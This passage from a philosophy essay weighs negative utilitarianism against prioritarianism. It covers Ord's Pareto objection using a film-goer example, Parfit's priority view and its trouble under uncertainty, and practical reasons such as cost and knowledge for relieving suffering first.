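Reducing the weight does not solve the problem. If suffering counts only 1.5 times as much as happiness, gaining 5 units of happiness in exchange for 4 of suffering makes a person better off by 1 but the outcome worse by 1. The conflict arises whenever the happiness exceeds the suffering but not by enough to cover the extra weight. Ord adds that people make such trades all the time, such as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to get to the theatre. A negative utilitarian would have a reason to stop them, even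 if everyone in the world made the trade and gained from it.

This violates the Pareto principle as Woodard states it, that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for none. Economists usually state the principle in terms of people's preferences, but Woodard's version concerns welfare, and the film example depends only on what is good for the man, not on what he prefers.

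The variable view does better with mild suffering. By the weights in the table, which change by 0.1 with each unit, the first 3 units of well-being have a total importance of 2.0 + 1.9 + 1.8 = 5.7, and the first 2 units of ill-being have 2.1 + 2.2 = 4.3. It is therefore better for the film-goer to stay if he has no other happiness or suffering. If someone who already has 7 units of well-being and 8 of ill-being makes the same trade, the added happiness has an importance of only 3.6 and the added suffering has 5.9. The outcome is then morally worse, although she too is better off by 1.

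A defender of priority could reply that the Pareto principle is false. Woodard mentions that Amartya Sen found a conflict between the principle and one kind of respect for liberty, and that Larry Temkin defends a form of egalitarianism that conflicts with it. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself have to say that blinding everyone would be an improvement in one respect if some people now see better than others, and some accept this. But Sen and Temkin think that liberty or equality matters in addition to welfare, whereas in the film example only the man's welfare changes, so their cases give a defender of priority only limited support. Woodard calls Ord's objection powerful but not decisive.

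A defender could also deny that the man is better off. If suffering counts double in his own life, he loses 4 units of welfare by watching the film and gains only 3, so he should go and eat. This removes the conflict, but also the moral priority, because the extra weight is now part of what is good for him. Ord points out that someone who made the stronger claim that happiness adds nothing to welfare could escape his objection in the same way. He considers this view of welfare crazy, though Gloor and Epicurus defend something close to it.

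Ross limits the claim to duties, which avoids ranking the outcomes, but the practical difficulty remains. If a friend has a stronger duty to spare the man 2 units of hunger than to let him have 3 units of enjoyment, she ought to make him leave the cinema. A defender would have to add that the man's consent cancels her duty. That seems reasonable for an adult at a film, but it does not help a parent choosing for a small child who cannot consent.

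A more promising reply is to give suffering extra weight only when comparing different people. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, quotes Johan Gustafsson's definition of a view of this kind. We add up each person's lifetime happiness and suffering, giving both equal weight, and then multiply the totals of people with bad lives by a number greater than 1. On this view, the film makes the outcome better whether it raises the film-goer's lifetime total from 500 to 501 or from −500 to −499.

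But this reply gives up much of Popper's view. If the man with the toothache and the man who would enjoy the recital both have good lives, their totals are positive, and ending the toothache gets no priority. It would get priority only if the man with the toothache had a bad life as a whole. Contestabile accepts that, if the weight also grows as lives get worse, this kind of negative utilitarianism amounts to giving priority to people who are worse off.

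### Priority to the worse off

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, defends prioritarianism, the view that we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are. Suppose we could raise either Tom's well-being from 10 to 20 or Ted's from 80 to 91. A classical utilitarian would help Ted, who would gain more. Parfit would help Tom, who would gain only slightly less and is much worse off.

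Parfit thinks Tom's low level is a reason to help him, and that this reason would be just as strong if Ted did not exist. He compares Tom to a mountaineer who finds it hard to breathe because she is high up, and who would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Prioritarianism therefore does not imply that it would be in any way better if everyone went blind.

Parfit's view also avoids the film-goer problem when we know what will happen. It weights benefits by how well off a person is overall, so an extra unit of welfare always makes the outcome better, whether it comes from less suffering or more happiness. Parfit concludes that his view cannot conflict with the Pareto principle when the outcomes are known.

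Popper's remark could support giving priority either to suffering or to the worse off, because it contrasts suffering with happiness and also a person who is badly off with "a man who is doing well anyway". To separate the two, Ord suggests imagining a case in which the better-off person is the one suffering. Suppose a woman with a wonderful life, at +50, has a headache, and an aspirin would spare her 2 units of suffering. A man with a wretched life, at −50, would get 2 units of happiness from listening to a record. We can help only one of them. We should give her the aspirin if suffering has priority, and give him the record if the worse off do.

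Ord thinks that anyone who would choose the record, or who is much less sure of their choice than in Popper's example, was at least partly concerned about the worse off all along. That seems right, and many people probably would choose the record. But they may be imagining that it would distract the man from his misery, which would also relieve suffering. His life is also so bad that he has a strong claim to help on almost any view, so people might choose the record even if they give some priority to relieving suffering.

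A more sensitive test keeps the two people equally well off. Suppose one woman has 10 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while another has neither, so both have a net welfare of 0. We could either remove 2 units of suffering from the first or give 2 units of happiness to the second. A prioritarian would be indifferent. A defender of Popper needs the intuition that relieving the suffering is better, which prioritarianism cannot explain. That intuition is much less vivid than the intuition that we should help someone in misery rather than someone who is doing well.

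### One person and several people

Prioritarianism has a problem like Ord's when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Tom and Ted are equally likely to be both at level 10 or both at level 80. One treatment would raise each of them by 10, but only if they are at level 10. Another would raise each of them by 11, but only if they are at level 80. The expected benefit to each man is 5 from the first treatment and 5.5 from the second. Parfit would still choose the first, though it is the worse bet for both men.

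Parfit defends this by pointing out that a treatment with a lower expected benefit need not lead to a worse result. If Tom and Ted turn out to be badly off, the treatment with the higher expected benefit will have done nothing for them when they most needed help. He therefore rejects the Pareto principle for expected benefits but keeps it for actual ones.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argue against prioritarianism in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, using the case of the young woman who will develop either a mild or a severe impairment and can take only one treatment. According to Mathison, they think a stranger deciding for her could reasonably choose either treatment, because she would gain equally from each. A prioritarian would have to choose the treatment for the severe impairment, because the woman would be worse off if she needed that one. But if the stranger were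 deciding for a group in which half would develop each impairment, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think he ought to help those who would be severely impaired.

If they are right, priority depends on several people having competing claims, which also counts against giving suffering moral priority within one person's life. When the film-goer weighs his hunger against his enjoyment, nobody else has a claim, and it is hard to see why anyone should weigh them by anything other than how they affect him. In the case of the dentist and the pianist, two people want help and one will go without. A defender of Popper could therefore keep the priority for choices between people and drop it for choices within one life. But that would not show that the priority goes to suffering rather than to the worse off.

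Porter thinks their argument relies on an intuition that is not decisive (*In Defence of the Priority View*, 2012). He accepts that prioritarianism may ignore the unity of a single person's life, but denies that this clearly counts against it as a theory of how to distribute benefits among people. McKerlie goes further and rejects the distinction, because he thinks a benefit to one person matters more at times when that person is worse off. The stranger's choice is therefore a disputed starting point. Mathison himself leans slightly towards treating the severe impairment even when there is only one patient.

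### Practical reasons for relieving suffering first

Classical utilitarians can also explain why relieving suffering seems to come first, even though they give it no extra weight. R. N. Smart thought it sensible to concentrate on suffering because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought the most useful thing to do for people was usually to remove their miseries. He added that Mill and Bentham might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a simple children's game, but would agree that an occasional visit to the dentist is better than chronic toothache. Knut Erik Tranøy thought that we know much more about pain than about pleasure.

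Agreement about what is bad supports giving priority to relief only if it makes relief more likely to succeed. A government that builds a concert hall may find that its citizens would have preferred a football pitch, whereas few people with toothache will object to a dentist. But this reason for priority should not apply to people who know each other well. A man who knows that his sister loves poetry can please her as reliably as he can relieve his brother's toothache by taking him to the dentist, yet most people would probably still expect him to help his brother first.

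Woodard points out that none of these philosophers cites evidence that people are more alike in what they find bad than in what they find good. In Gómez-Emilsson's survey, people's worst experiences were more varied than their best. This is weak evidence either way, since people can suffer in different ways and still agree that all of them are bad.

The claim that we know more about relieving suffering than about promoting happiness is also uncertain. Woodard cites evidence that people are often less aware of their bad feelings than of their good ones, and someone who does not notice his stress will not ask for help with it. Toothache is an unusually favourable example, because the sufferer knows he has it and a dentist can usually end it, whereas grief has no comparable treatment.

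Cost seems a better explanation, because the same £100 usually does more good for someone who lacks food or medicine than for someone who is comfortable, and many people who are suffering lack such things. Ord thinks it is perfectly reasonable to concentrate on suffering because doing so is often more effective, and that almost all classical utilitarians would agree. But Woodard observes that this is a reason to help people who are worse off, whether or not they are suffering. It doesn't make the point where suffering ends and happiness begins especially important.

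We can test the explanation with a case in which misery is expensive to relieve. Suppose £50,000 could either reduce a patient's chronic pain by 5 units of welfare or pay for concerts that would give a contented audience 10 units in total. A classical utilitarian should choose the concerts. Someone who chooses the patient cannot be doing so because relief produces more welfare per pound. They might be giving priority to suffering, to the person who is worse off, or to one large benefit over many small ones. To rule out the last two, the concerts would have to benefit a single person who was as badly off overall as the patient.

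Even if practical reasons do not explain every judgement, they suit the purpose for which Popper proposed his principle. Governments know little about what would make each citizen happy, and can do great damage by imposing their own idea of it. Woodard suggests that people who are doing well may mainly need the liberty to pursue what they enjoy, while people who are suffering may need attention and care. For these reasons, a government could spend more on clinics than on concert halls while believing that a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering.
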